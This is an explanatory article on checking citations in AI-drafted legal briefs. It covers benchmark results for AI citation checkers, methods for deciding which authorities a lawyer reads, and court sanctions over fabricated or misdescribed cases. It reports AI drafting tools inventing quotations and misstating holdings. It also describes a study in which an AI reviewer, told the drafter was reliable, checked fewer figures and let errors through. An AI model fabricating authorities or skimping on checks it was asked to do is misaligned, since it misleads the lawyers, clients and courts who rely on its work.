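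Liu and colleagues ran the systems on 390 of the texts. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made programming agent, using Opus 4.8 with access to CourtListener and the web.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B agent | 65.0% | 28.9% |

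The percentages imply about 314 errors in these texts. The GPT-5 agent found about 265 of them and raised roughly 385 false alarms, or about one per excerpt. Claude Code found about 197 and raised around 60 false alarms. A lawyer with time to check every flag would prefer the GPT-5 agent, while a law clerk screening many filings might well prefer Claude Code. The two systems differ in model, software and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5 or Opus 4.8 is better at this task.

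Recall also depends heavily on the kind of error.

| Fault | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Claude Code found almost no wrong pages. Excluding wrong pages from the count raises its recall to about 75 percent and the GPT-5 agent's to about 91 percent.

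Liu, Stammbach and Henderson reported in a blog post about an earlier version of the study, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, that GPT-5 caught only 18.2 percent of wrong pages. They attributed this to missing page numbers in free databases, not to the model. Missing page numbers matter, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Most of the opinions that the agents retrieved did have page numbers, and the later version of the paper gives 52.8 percent for what appears to be the same task. Verma's models also missed many wrong pages when given the text of the page.

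### Real cases the database lacks

Of the 132 sound citations missing from CourtListener's lookup, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent as hallucinated, apparently because it treated an empty result as proof that a citation was fake. The GPT-5 agent flagged 25 percent. It confirmed 40 through other searches and left 33 undecided, which is the right answer when the evidence is inconclusive.

CourtListener had no entry for *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442. The agent searched the web, found a federal court document from a 2014 case that cited *Walters* by the same number, and marked the citation as verified. Documents from a case that old are very unlikely to contain a citation invented by AI. Filings from the past three years would be weaker evidence.

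Claude Code flagged only 11 percent of the 132 citations. It often looked for the opinion itself without checking the Westlaw number. This avoids false alarms, but a brief that cites a real case with a wrong number could pass.

### Why GPT-5 missed errors

By the same arithmetic, the GPT-5 agent missed 49 errors. About 25 were wrong pages, 22 were misrepresented cases and two were misquotations. Liu and colleagues attributed 18 of the 49 misses to the agent using up its 30 steps before it had checked the citation. Another 15 were reliability failures, in which the agent stopped early, overlooked part of the excerpt or gave its answer in the wrong format.

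The agent also repeated searches unnecessarily. In 40 percent of the runs, it looked up the same citation more than once, usually after an unproductive search, when it could have drawn a conclusion. In 8 percent of the runs, it found a passage, searched for it again in slightly different words, and sometimes then treated a citation it had already confirmed as doubtful.

More steps and better software could fix many of these failures without a better model. But longer documents are harder to check. The median excerpt has two citations, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than a thousand.

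### Whole opinions from New York

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, report much higher scores. They gave seven models the full text of recent decisions from New York's highest court, along with short descriptions of the kind lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as "(holding that ...)". A model had written the descriptions and then altered many of them. Of the 3,396 descriptions, a quarter were supported, half contradicted the decision, and a quarter made a claim that was not in it. Gemini 3 Flash sorted 97 percent of them correctly, and all but one of the models scored at least 90 percent.

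The models were better at detecting contradictions than missing support. On average, they labeled as supported 4.3 percent of the descriptions that the opinion contradicted, but 15.4 percent of those with no basis in the opinion, such as when a real case is cited for a point it never discusses. They were right 97 percent of the time when the description changed a condition in the court's rule, but 86 percent when it attributed the majority's holding to a dissent or the reverse.

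Some of these errors are debatable. One description called a case an appeal "involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion cites the New York statute on that offense by number but never describes it in words. At least six of the models marked the description as supported, which is an error according to the answer key. Demir and Canbaz attribute it to a model relying on outside legal knowledge instead of the text. A practicing lawyer would probably agree with the models, since the description is accurate and anyone can look up the statute.

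The researchers also suggest that having several models vote could catch more errors. But at least four of the seven models were wrong on 158 of the descriptions, so a majority vote would have been right about 95 percent of the time, slightly less often than Gemini 3 Flash alone. Gemini 3 Flash had selected the real examples that the researchers based the descriptions on, and it may have written the descriptions, which could have raised its score.

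### Why the results differ

Verma's low figures, 37 to 61 percent, come from citations to the wrong page of the right case, so they don't measure how often models catch misrepresented cases. In the wrong-page test, the case always supported the legal rule, so a model that remembered the case had some reason to answer yes. A wrong page is also a less serious fault than a false holding. A judge who turns to page 371 of the casino case can still find the point seven pages earlier, but a false account of what a court held may lead a judge to decide a case wrongly.

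The most relevant figure for false statements about real cases is the 83.2 percent that Liu and colleagues report for the GPT-5 agent. The agent may do worse on AI-drafted briefs. More than half of the benchmark's examples of such statements are single sentences that state a case's main holding, which are probably easier to check than one clause in a long argument. When a model has rewritten a proposition, the new version may also misstate the law in general, so a checker could suspect it without reading the opinion.

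Inserted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones. A model that drafts a brief usually picks a case on the right topic, so Verma's unrelated cases are far easier to spot than most real errors. Citations to a reporter that doesn't exist are also far easier to spot. Verma's related cases, of which models caught 74 to 93 percent, seem closer to the errors in a careless draft, but they don't cover the subtlest ones, such as citing the invented *Orrin v. Pell* without mentioning its three-week condition. The rewritten propositions in LePhantomCite include some errors like that, but the published results don't list them separately.

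The studies also tested different tasks. Verma's models answered one question about one marked citation, while the agents had to find the errors in an excerpt and copy them out. Verma reports a false positive rate, and Liu and colleagues report precision, which depends on how many errors the text contains. On opinions, GPT-5 caught 55.5 percent of wrong pages and wrongly flagged 11.6 percent of sound citations. At those rates, about 61 percent of a checker's flags would be correct if 25 of 100 citations were bad, but only about 20 percent if five were. Roughly a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, so precision would probably be lower on a careful lawyer's brief.

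None of these studies measured how many of the same errors a lawyer would catch in the same time, so they can't show whether the software is better or worse than a lawyer at this work.

### Newer models and commercial checkers

The newest model tested, Opus 4.8, is older than those on sale in December 2026, and nobody seems to have published results for the current models on either benchmark. They would probably do better, particularly with more time to reason and more steps. But newer models aren't always more faithful to a text they are given. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 ranking of how often models add unsupported claims when they summarize a document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did so 6.5 to 19.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Because the ranking tests how models summarize general documents, it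 is only indirect evidence of how well they check legal citations.

*GANDR* (2026) describes a system that audits claims in AI-written legal answers, so the errors it looks for arose naturally. Two annotators with legal training judged a sample of the claims. Against their judgments, the audit had a precision of 80.2 percent and a recall of 87.5 percent. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of claims from each of the tool's four verdicts, three of which count as flags. The results imply that about two-thirds of the sample deserved a flag, so a program that flagged every claim would have had a precision of about 67 percent and perfect recall. The tool's verdict matched the annotators' only 45.8 percent of the time. Often both verdicts indicated a problem but differed on whether the source partly supported the claim, didn't support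 it, or was the wrong source. A lawyer could use such a tool to decide which claims to check, but shouldn't rely on it to identify what is wrong with them.

Most of the evidence on commercial citation checkers comes from the companies that sell them. Filevine's *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* describes a test of the company's own product on 68 federal filings for which courts had sanctioned or admonished lawyers. The product audited 2,073 citations and verified 61.8 percent of them, and Filevine's researchers compared its output with the courts' orders. The test has the strength of using real filings, but court orders are a poor answer key because they list only the errors that somebody noticed. Filings that led to sanctions also tend to contain blatant errors, so success on them is weak evidence that the product would catch a slightly misstated holding in a brief where every case is real.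 No independent test of a commercial citation checker seems to have been published.

Legaltech Hub's *AI Writes the Brief, AI Checks the Brief. What Could Go Wrong?* argues that the failure rate of such products is nearly impossible to measure, because a missed error is discovered only if someone else catches it. That is true of live filings, but a law firm can test a checker with errors it plants itself. It could take an old brief whose citations its lawyers have read and confirmed, and alter twenty of the propositions to imitate the errors found in AI drafts, such as dropping a condition, presenting dictum as a holding, or attributing the losing side's argument to the court. The firm would then run the checker on the brief and count the planted errors it missed and the sound citations it flagged.

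## Deciding which citations a person must read

A lawyer who knows a checker's recall and false positive rate can estimate how it will perform on a particular brief. Suppose a brief offers 40 citations as direct support, but two don't support the claims made for them. The table applies the rates Verma measured for two models on wrong pages in court opinions.

| | GPT-5.4 with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 |
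|---|---|---|
| Recall | 59.8% | 36.5% |
| False positive rate | 13.1% | 4.1% |
| Unsupported citations flagged, of 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Sound citations flagged, of 38 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Citations not flagged | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| Share of those that are unsupported | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Chance of missing at least one | 64% | 87% |

The last row assumes the checker's misses are independent. Checkers probably do better on misstated holdings than on wrong pages, and Verma's models also had higher recall on briefs. But even at the 82 percent recall GPT-5.4 reached on briefs, the chance of missing at least one of the two errors is about one in three.

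An unflagged citation is therefore less likely to be bad than it was before the check (5 percent), but nobody has verified it. The model may have approved it because the page was on the right topic, or the software may never have checked the claim. *GANDR*, for example, splits an answer into separate claims before auditing them, and its reported recall doesn't count claims lost in the splitting.

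A reassuring label can also make the next reader careless. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check short business briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The reviewer was a model, so this is only weak evidence of how lawyers would behave.

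### Models that can decline to answer

A checker would be more useful if it flagged when it had no good answer. Demir tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), using all 5,314 test questions in CaseHOLD, the set of five-option questions about missing holdings. In 1,670 of them, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. He also added a sixth option, "none of the listed holdings", to every question.

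Six of the models were ordinary generative ones. The other four were decision models, a type that first appeared in September 2026. Decision models return a probability for each option instead of writing text, so a user can set the minimum probability for accepting an answer.

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was correct | Declined when one was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
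| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The table lists the most and the least cautious model of each type. Jev was the most cautious overall, but it declined about a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Gemini 3.8 Flash arguably had the better balance. When Demir adjusted the decision models to decline answerable questions as rarely as Gemini did, none recognized as many of the unanswerable ones.

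### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Demir also tested a rule that accepts an answer only if a generative model and a decision model choose the same option, and otherwise sends the question to a person. He paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with a decision model from Perplexity and ran them on 3,720 of the questions.

| | Gemini alone | Both models must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4% | 9.4% |
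| Unnecessary reviews | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Correct results | 78.5% | 78.0% |

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir calls this ratio *k* and scores each approach with a simple formula:

cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

If the two errors are equally bad (*k* = 1), the weighted error total for 100 questions is 21.4 with Gemini alone and 22.1 with the rule, so the rule isn't worth using. If a wrong citation is five times as bad (*k* = 5), the total is 95.0 with Gemini alone and 59.7 with the rule. At *k* = 10, the best approach for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2 percent or less. Demir knows of no measured value of *k* for legal research, and it surely differs between a rough memo and an appellate brief.

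The formula understates the work because it counts a review only when the correct holding was among the options. A person would also have to review the questions where the models rightly accepted no holding. About 31 percent of the questions had no correct holding among the options, so the figures imply that the rule accepted no holding for between 35 and 44 percent of all questions.

Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both can pick the same wrong holding. About half of Gemini's wrong citations survived the rule this way. A California lawyer relied on this kind of cross-check in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. He used ChatGPT to improve his draft, ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok to catch errors, and never read the final version (Mixon, 2025, *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*). Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21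 were fabricated.

Unlike in real cite-checking, the models in Demir's test chose from a short list and saw only the passage that cited the case, never the cited opinion, so the test doesn't measure how well they would judge support after reading the opinion. The generative models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, or had none, and might do better with more time. Real briefs also won't have the same share of missing authorities. Demir presents the method as a way to direct a lawyer's reading to the most likely errors, and says it does not remove the duty to read.

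### When reading an unflagged citation is worth the time

Lijo's paper also contains a model of when checking AI work pays for itself. Suppose a citation has probability *q* of being bad, and a reader needs *t* minutes on average to find an error that is there. Correcting it costs *r* minutes, and missing it costs *c* minutes later. The first minute of reading then has a chance of about *q*/*t* of finding an error, which would save *c* − *r* minutes. Reading is worthwhile if that expected saving is more than the minute spent:

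*q* > *t* / (*c* − *r*)

Nobody seems to have measured these times for legal citations, so these numbers are only an illustration. If checking a citation for an error takes 15 minutes, correcting an error takes 30, and missing one leads to 40 hours of work, the threshold is 15 / (2,400 − 30), or about 0.6 percent. The unflagged citations in the example brief are bad 2.4 or 3.4 percent of the time, so a lawyer should read them. With GPT-5.4 as the checker, skipping them would save time only if a missed error led to less than about 11 hours of work. The true loss is probably greater for most filed briefs, and much of it falls on the client, the opponent and the court.

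A lawyer could reasonably read less if a tool had proved reliable enough. According to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI permits less checking where earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". But the necessary testing is extensive. To show with 95 percent confidence that a tool's error rate is below 0.6 percent, a lawyer would need to check about 470 citations in a row without finding an error. Twenty citations without an error are still compatible with an error rate of 14 percent. Williams adds that results from one task may not apply to another, and that vendors keep changing their models.

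### Three ways to divide the reading

Suppose the argument depends on 12 of the 40 citations, the two errors are equally likely to be in any citation, and a reader spends 15 minutes on each citation and misses no errors. With GPT-5.4's rates, the options compare as follows.

| What a person reads | Citations read | Hours | Unsupported citations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only flagged citations | 6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
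| Only the 12 that carry the argument | 12 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Those 12, plus any others flagged | 16 | 4 | 0.6 |
| All 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

**Reading only the citations that software flags** suits someone, such as a law clerk, who has to screen more filings than they could read. Any error they find is one the court might otherwise have missed. This approach is a poor choice for the person who signs the brief, because it leaves most citations unread.

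**Reading the citations the argument depends on** puts effort where an error would do the most damage. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), a study of citation checking in scientific papers, similarly suggests that publishers start with the citations behind central conclusions. Judges sometimes work this way too. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes a Minnesota judge who looked up and read the key cases that the lawyers cited, and who declined to endorse Westlaw's Quick Check tool as a substitute. But a lawyer, unlike a judge checking someone else's argument, vouches for every sentence in her own, including those about minor cases. If nobody has time to read a cited case and the argument works without it, the lawyer can delete the citation.

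**Reading every authority** is the safest option, and some courts expect it. In *Noland*, which APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025) reprints, the court warned that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified", and that lawyers cannot delegate this check to AI. Ten hours of reading is expensive, especially for a client with a small claim. But a lawyer who drafted the brief without AI would have spent much of that time reading the same cases, so the reading is partly research that drafting with AI postponed. Any estimate of the time AI saves should therefore include it.

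Getting most of the citations right is unlikely to satisfy a court. *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, describes a lawyer who told an appeals court that 90 percent of his citations were accurate, which did not impress the court. The example brief would be 95 percent accurate even with both errors still in it.

For a brief that a lawyer will file, the best policy is to read every authority and use the software to set the order. The flagged citations and those the argument depends on come first, while there is still time to rewrite. If the software flags a citation the lawyer has already approved, that is also a good reason to have a colleague read the authority. Finding important cases that the draft failed to cite takes separate research because, as Williams points out, nothing in the text indicates what is missing.

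People without lawyers have the same problem and fewer resources. New York's model rule, which judges may adopt, requires anyone who uses AI in a filing, with or without a lawyer, to review it carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated material. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92 percent of their civil legal problems, so a chatbot may be the only help available. Expecting such a person to read 40 opinions is unrealistic. A shorter filing that cites only four or five cases that the person has found for free and read would be much safer than a long one that looks more professional.

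### A record for each citation

A general instruction to verify AI output is easy to ignore. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed AI hallucinations even though the firm's written policy required independent verification. A record for each citation makes the duty specific and shows which checks still need to be done.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposition, exactly as in the brief | A landlord who ignores written notice of a hazard in a shared area for three weeks must pay for the injury it causes. |
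| Passage and page | "leaves it unfixed for three weeks must pay for the injury it causes", with the page number and the source of the copy |
| Grade | Supported; holding |
| Later history | Citator run on the day of filing. One trial court distinguished *Orrin* because the tenant had only telephoned. |
| Reader | Name and date |

The grade comes from the scale running from "supported" to "cannot be determined". The passage matters most, because a second person can compare it with the proposition in under a minute, and because it is hard to fill in honestly without opening the opinion.

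The record must contain the exact sentence because a grade applies only to that wording, and later edits can drop a condition. Ordinary software can compare the final brief with the record and list every sentence that has changed since a person checked it.

The reader recorded for each citation should be a person, not a product or "the team", particularly when lawyers share work. *AI in the courts* (Ehrlich, 2025) reproduces a ruling about a lawyer who sent AI-generated research to colleagues at another firm without telling them where it came from. The colleagues put it in a brief without checking it. If they had seen a blank space for the reader's name, they would have known to check. When a junior lawyer reads a case, the standard in *Noland* still requires the responsible attorney to read it, so the record needs room for both names.

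The same format works for checking an opponent's brief. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, recommends giving the court a detailed list or table of suspected errors and clearly recording the time spent on them in case the court awards fees.

### Correcting the claim

When a case does not support a sentence, the natural response is to look for a better citation. But the sentence itself may be wrong. The lawyer should first decide what she can truthfully say, and then choose among four repairs:

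- Narrow the claim to what the court decided.
- Keep the claim and cite another authority, after reading it.
- Present the claim as her own argument, with no suggestion that a court has accepted it.
- Delete the claim.

Suppose a draft says, "Under *Orrin*, a landlord must pay for any hazard that a tenant reports by telephone." An accurate version would say the court held a landlord liable after three weeks' written notice and remarked that telephone notice would "probably" be enough. The lawyer could then argue that her client's telephone call should count.

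The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a 2026 California dispute over a dog in which the owner's lawyer corrected a citation but left her claim unsupported. She had cited a nonexistent 1995 case, *Marriage of Teegarden*, for the idea that courts deciding custody look to the stability of those involved. When the other side objected, she called the citation a typing error and substituted a real *Teegarden* decision from 1986. She went on citing that case for much the same idea, although it was about financial support for a husband with lupus, had nothing to do with pets, and did not focus on emotional stability.

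*Teegarden* and another fake case had also appeared in the lawyer's first letter. The opposing lawyer copied both into the order he drafted for the court, and the court approved it. A correction therefore has to cover every place the claim appears, including headings, summaries, declarations and proposed orders.

One bad citation is also a reason to recheck the rest of the document, since the same drafting process probably produced the other citations. In the ruling that Ehrlich reproduces, the lawyers submitted a revised brief without the research that had raised concerns, but it still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Barago describes a similar failure in *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, where the plaintiff filed several notices of correction without fixing everything the defendant had identified.

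Errors are much easier to fix before filing. Afterward, the lawyer has to tell the court and the other side what was wrong, and the court may limit what the lawyer can change. In *Support Community v. MPH International*, according to Barago, a judge let the defendant withdraw a motion and refile it without the hallucinated cases and citations, but did not allow any new authority or argument in their place.

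## How courts treat real cases cited for things they do not say

Under Rule 11(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a brief in a U.S. federal trial court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe each legal contention has a basis in existing law or in a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. People who represent themselves make the same certification, though judges usually expect less of them. Many state courts have a similar rule.

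Lawyers also owe the court a professional duty of candor. Most states base this duty on the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court and requires her to correct any important false statement of law she has already made. If she knows of a decision in the controlling jurisdiction that directly contradicts her client's position, and the other side has not cited it, she has to disclose it. Suppose she is in the state where *Orrin v. Pell* is binding, and her client is a landlord who for a month ignored a tenant's letter about a dark shared stairway. She has to disclose *Orrin* if the other side hasn't cited it, but she can still argue that the court should limit or overrule it.

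Rule 11 and Model Rule 3.3 treat honest mistakes differently. A lawyer who sincerely trusted an AI draft can still break Rule 11 by failing to make a reasonable inquiry. Model Rule 3.3 requires knowledge, so she has probably not broken it when she files the brief. But if an opponent then tells her that a cited case does not support her sentence, and she reads the opinion, sees the problem and leaves the sentence in place, she is now knowingly making a false statement.

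### How far a lawyer may push a case

Courts leave lawyers room to argue for new readings. In *Golden Eagle v. Burroughs* (1986), a trial judge had sanctioned a law firm partly because it presented an argument for extending the law as if courts had already accepted it. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that Rule 11 does not require lawyers to label such arguments, since existing law and an extension of it are often hard to tell apart. Under the official notes to the 1993 version of the rule, lawyers still need not label an argument for changing the law, but judges should be more tolerant of one that is labeled.

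*Golden Eagle* was about labeling an argument, so it doesn't permit a lawyer to misreport what a court did. A quotation can mislead even when every word is real. In *Precision Specialty Metals v. United States* (2003), a government lawyer took too long to file a document that a judge wanted "forthwith". To defend herself, she quoted a definition of the word from an earlier opinion but left out the next sentence, where the court said that in court practice it usually means within 24 hours. The Federal Circuit upheld her formal reprimand.

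### A patent brief in Kansas

A 2026 decision contains an unusually detailed comparison of a brief with the real cases it cited. Lexos sued the retailer Overstock for infringing its patents on changing the look of a cursor on a website. Lexos's technical expert had used only half of the agreed definition of "cursor image", and Overstock asked the judge to exclude his testimony. Lexos replied in its brief that courts prefer to let jurors hear such an expert and weigh the error themselves. One of its lawyers had used generative AI to research and draft the brief without checking the authorities the AI produced.

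In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas listed the problems in eleven entries. Only one entry was about a case that does not exist, and the docket number cited for that case belonged to a Social Security appeal that the same judge had handled. Several of the other entries concerned real decisions about experts.

| Case | What Lexos cited it for | What the court in that case did |
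|---|---|---|
| *Rodriguez-Felix* | The Tenth Circuit prefers cross-examination to exclusion | Upheld the exclusion of an expert on eyewitnesses; the quoted words come from another case, *Daubert* |
| *i4i v. Microsoft* | Courts should not exclude experts over correctable errors about a patent's meaning | Left objections to a damages expert and a survey for cross-examination; nobody had misread the patent |
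| *AVM v. Intel* | Cross-examination should resolve weaknesses in an expert's report | Excluded both experts |
| *Liquid Dynamics* | Experts who partly misread a patent may still testify if their method is sound | Upheld the exclusion of expert evidence based on a misreading |

The judge wrote that Lexos's statement of law for *Rodriguez-Felix* was not incorrect, but listed the citation anyway because the case did not contain the quotation or discuss the point. A lawyer who knew *i4i* could have cited it honestly by reporting that the court had left disputes about an expert's data to cross-examination, then arguing that an incomplete definition should be treated the same way.

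The citation to *Liquid Dynamics* is the worst of the four. In that case the Federal Circuit, whose decisions bind trial courts on patent law, ruled against an expert for much the same kind of mistake. A lawyer who knew that might well have had a duty to disclose the case as adverse authority. The brief described it as helpful to Lexos, which hid the fact that it was the strongest precedent against Lexos.

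Overstock noticed the errors and attached a table of them to its next brief. Eight days later, Lexos asked to file a corrected version, which would have removed or fixed the bad citations but also added a new authority and more argument. The judge found that all five Lexos lawyers named in the signature blocks had violated Rule 11(b). One had never looked at the brief before his side filed it. Another, the local lawyer in Kansas, had read it in full on the day it was due and said that none of the quotations or citations had drawn his attention. The judge imposed no further sanctions on one of the five and sanctioned the other four in proportion to their roles.

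### *Leiske v. Kidd*

The best-documented example of a failed correction comes from Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes about companies. The plaintiffs had won a ruling on advancement, in which a company pays someone's legal bills while a case is pending. The defendants challenged the ruling, and on January 22, 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer, from Richards, Layton & Finger, filed a brief defending it.

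On January 27, the defendants pointed out that the brief contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the lawyer admitted in a letter to the court that someone had used a generative AI tool to revise the brief's text and that he had not verified the citations before filing. He attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. If his account is accurate, this is a rare documented example of errors from AI revision rather than AI research. The corrected brief he filed with the letter removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements.

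In *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery gave *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* as an example of a real case cited for something it does not say. The corrected brief still cited *Perconti* for the claim that, according to Delaware courts, fiduciaries (people who must act in another's interest, such as company directors) almost always have financial stakes aligned with those of the entities they serve. Vice Chancellor Will found that *Perconti* does not say this. The case is about using corporate funds for personal benefit, which, if anything, suggests a conflict between the fiduciary's interests and the company's.

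The defendants wrote to the court again, listing the remaining false descriptions and similar problems in another of the plaintiffs' briefs. On January 29, the plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". He also accused the defendants of exploiting the errors and said they should have conferred with him before going to the court. Will rejected that complaint because parties confer to settle disagreements, and she saw nothing to negotiate about false citations.

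The errors did not cost the clients their case. Will ruled for the plaintiffs on February 2 but kept the question of sanctions open. On July 1, she ordered the lawyer and his firm to show why she should not sanction them. She asked the lawyer to explain:

- when and how someone used the AI tool, who wrote the prompts, and how the output got into the brief;
- what instructions the paralegal had received, and whether any lawyer had checked the cited text;
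- why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the propositions, and whether he had personally read the opinions at that point.

A lawyer could answer most of these questions from a dated record of who read each case. The firm had to describe its training and its written policies on AI. Under the Chancery rule, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances, and Will asked whether there were any.

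The lawyer and the firm apologized and asked Will not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions* reports that another firm then asked permission to submit information about what it called inconsistencies in their account. In November, Will ordered the lawyer to pay the court $2,500 for carelessly failing to verify the brief, but decided not to penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

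The lawyer had filed his correction within a day, so delay was not the problem. Delaware Litigation, a practitioner's blog, concludes from the July order that a lawyer who discovers such errors must notify the court promptly, file a completely correct version as soon as possible, take full responsibility and explain what happened. Promptness and completeness can conflict, because reading every cited opinion may take days. A lawyer can notify the court at once, withdraw the affected passages, and file the new brief only after someone has read the cases.

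### What lawyers said when courts asked

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit judges themselves raised the errors in the reply brief with 16 false quotations. A reply brief is normally the last one in an appeal, so the other side had no regular opportunity to answer it. Besides misdescribing *Edwards* and *Lewis*, the brief cited *United States v. Miller* for the idea that official fraud documents create an evidentiary presumption, but the judges could not find that idea in the opinion. The brief also misstated the record by claiming that an opponent had never served a formal motion for sanctions.

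The lawyer first blamed the errors on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges read the summaries of her cited cases on the free sites she named and found none of the false quotations or propositions there. She did not admit using AI until they asked her directly. Elrod ordered her to pay $2,500 because she had not verified the AI text and had not been forthcoming. As in *Leiske*, the brief's errors did not lose the appeal. The appeal was about a penalty against her colleague, which the court had already thrown out.

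A government lawyer in North Carolina lost far more over a brief defending the Department of Defense's refusal to cover GLP-1 drugs for some military retirees. The brief misquoted a Fourth Circuit opinion, attributed false quotations to other cases, and misstated holdings, according to *More Than a Fine*, a post by the law firm Klemchuk. The plaintiff, a retired Air Force colonel and lawyer representing himself, noticed the errors and told the court.

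Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* (2026) describes what followed. The government lawyer wrote that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, and he did not mention AI. He admitted using it only when the judge questioned him about particular errors at a hearing. He testified that he had panicked after saving over his draft, but the judge did not believe him because he had filed the brief a week before it was due. His office fired him the day after the hearing. The judge publicly reprimanded him in April 2026 but did not fine him, reasoning that losing his career was already a harsher penalty than courts usually impose for such errors.

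The Justice Department's internal ethics office also investigated him. In November, it announced that it had referred two department lawyers for possible discipline, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026). Their conduct included giving confidential documents to a public AI service and misleading a judge about how AI errors got into a filing. The office did not name the lawyers, so it is unclear whether he is one of them.

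Errors by prosecutors can also affect people's liberty. In August 2026, a California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI errors in four Nevada County criminal cases (Johnson, 2026, *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*). A defendant in jail, particularly one without a lawyer, can do little to check what a prosecutor claims a case held.

Candor can help a lawyer avoid sanctions. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2026) declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed erroneous AI-drafted legal arguments. The judge relied on the lawyer's account of what had happened and his understanding of how serious it was, but warned that another mistake in the case might lead to sanctions.

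Repeating errors after a warning counts against a lawyer. In the New York appeal *LeTennier*, a lawyer cited many of his fake cases after he had learned of the problem, according to the New York State Bar Association. The court also objected to how he had described some real cases. It fined him $5,000 for the AI-related misconduct, and fined him and his client $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal.

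Judges seem to punish evasion more than error, but there is no standard penalty. The lawyers in *Leiske* and *Fletcher* both had to pay $2,500, although only one had quickly disclosed his use of AI. The decisions also come from different courts, and most of the briefs contained false quotations or fake cases as well as misdescribed ones, so it is hard to tell how a court would treat a lawyer whose only fault was misstating a few real holdings.

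### English courts

Britain's best-known ruling on AI citations, from 2025, decided two cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. *Ayinde* was mainly about cases that did not exist, but *Al-Haroun* also involved real cases that were miscited. Of the 45 authorities cited in *Al-Haroun*, 18 were fictitious. Many of the rest did not contain the words quoted from them, did not support the propositions they were cited for, or had nothing to do with the application. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

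The court referred a lawyer in each case to their professional regulator. It did not start contempt proceedings, but Dame Victoria Sharp warned that this was not a precedent, according to *‘Severe sanctions’ for lawyers who fail to verify AI research* in Today's Wills and Probate. Other possible sanctions include public admonition, costs orders and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

Software can distort real rules as well as real cases. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), a junior lawyer asked the High Court of England and Wales to release a departing liquidator, the person who winds up a failed company. The application included a false version of a real insolvency rule. The respondent did not appear, so no opponent could object. According to the law firm Conyers, the judge became suspicious because he could not see what power he had to grant the request. The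 junior lawyer then used AI to draft two letters answering the judge's questions about the false text.

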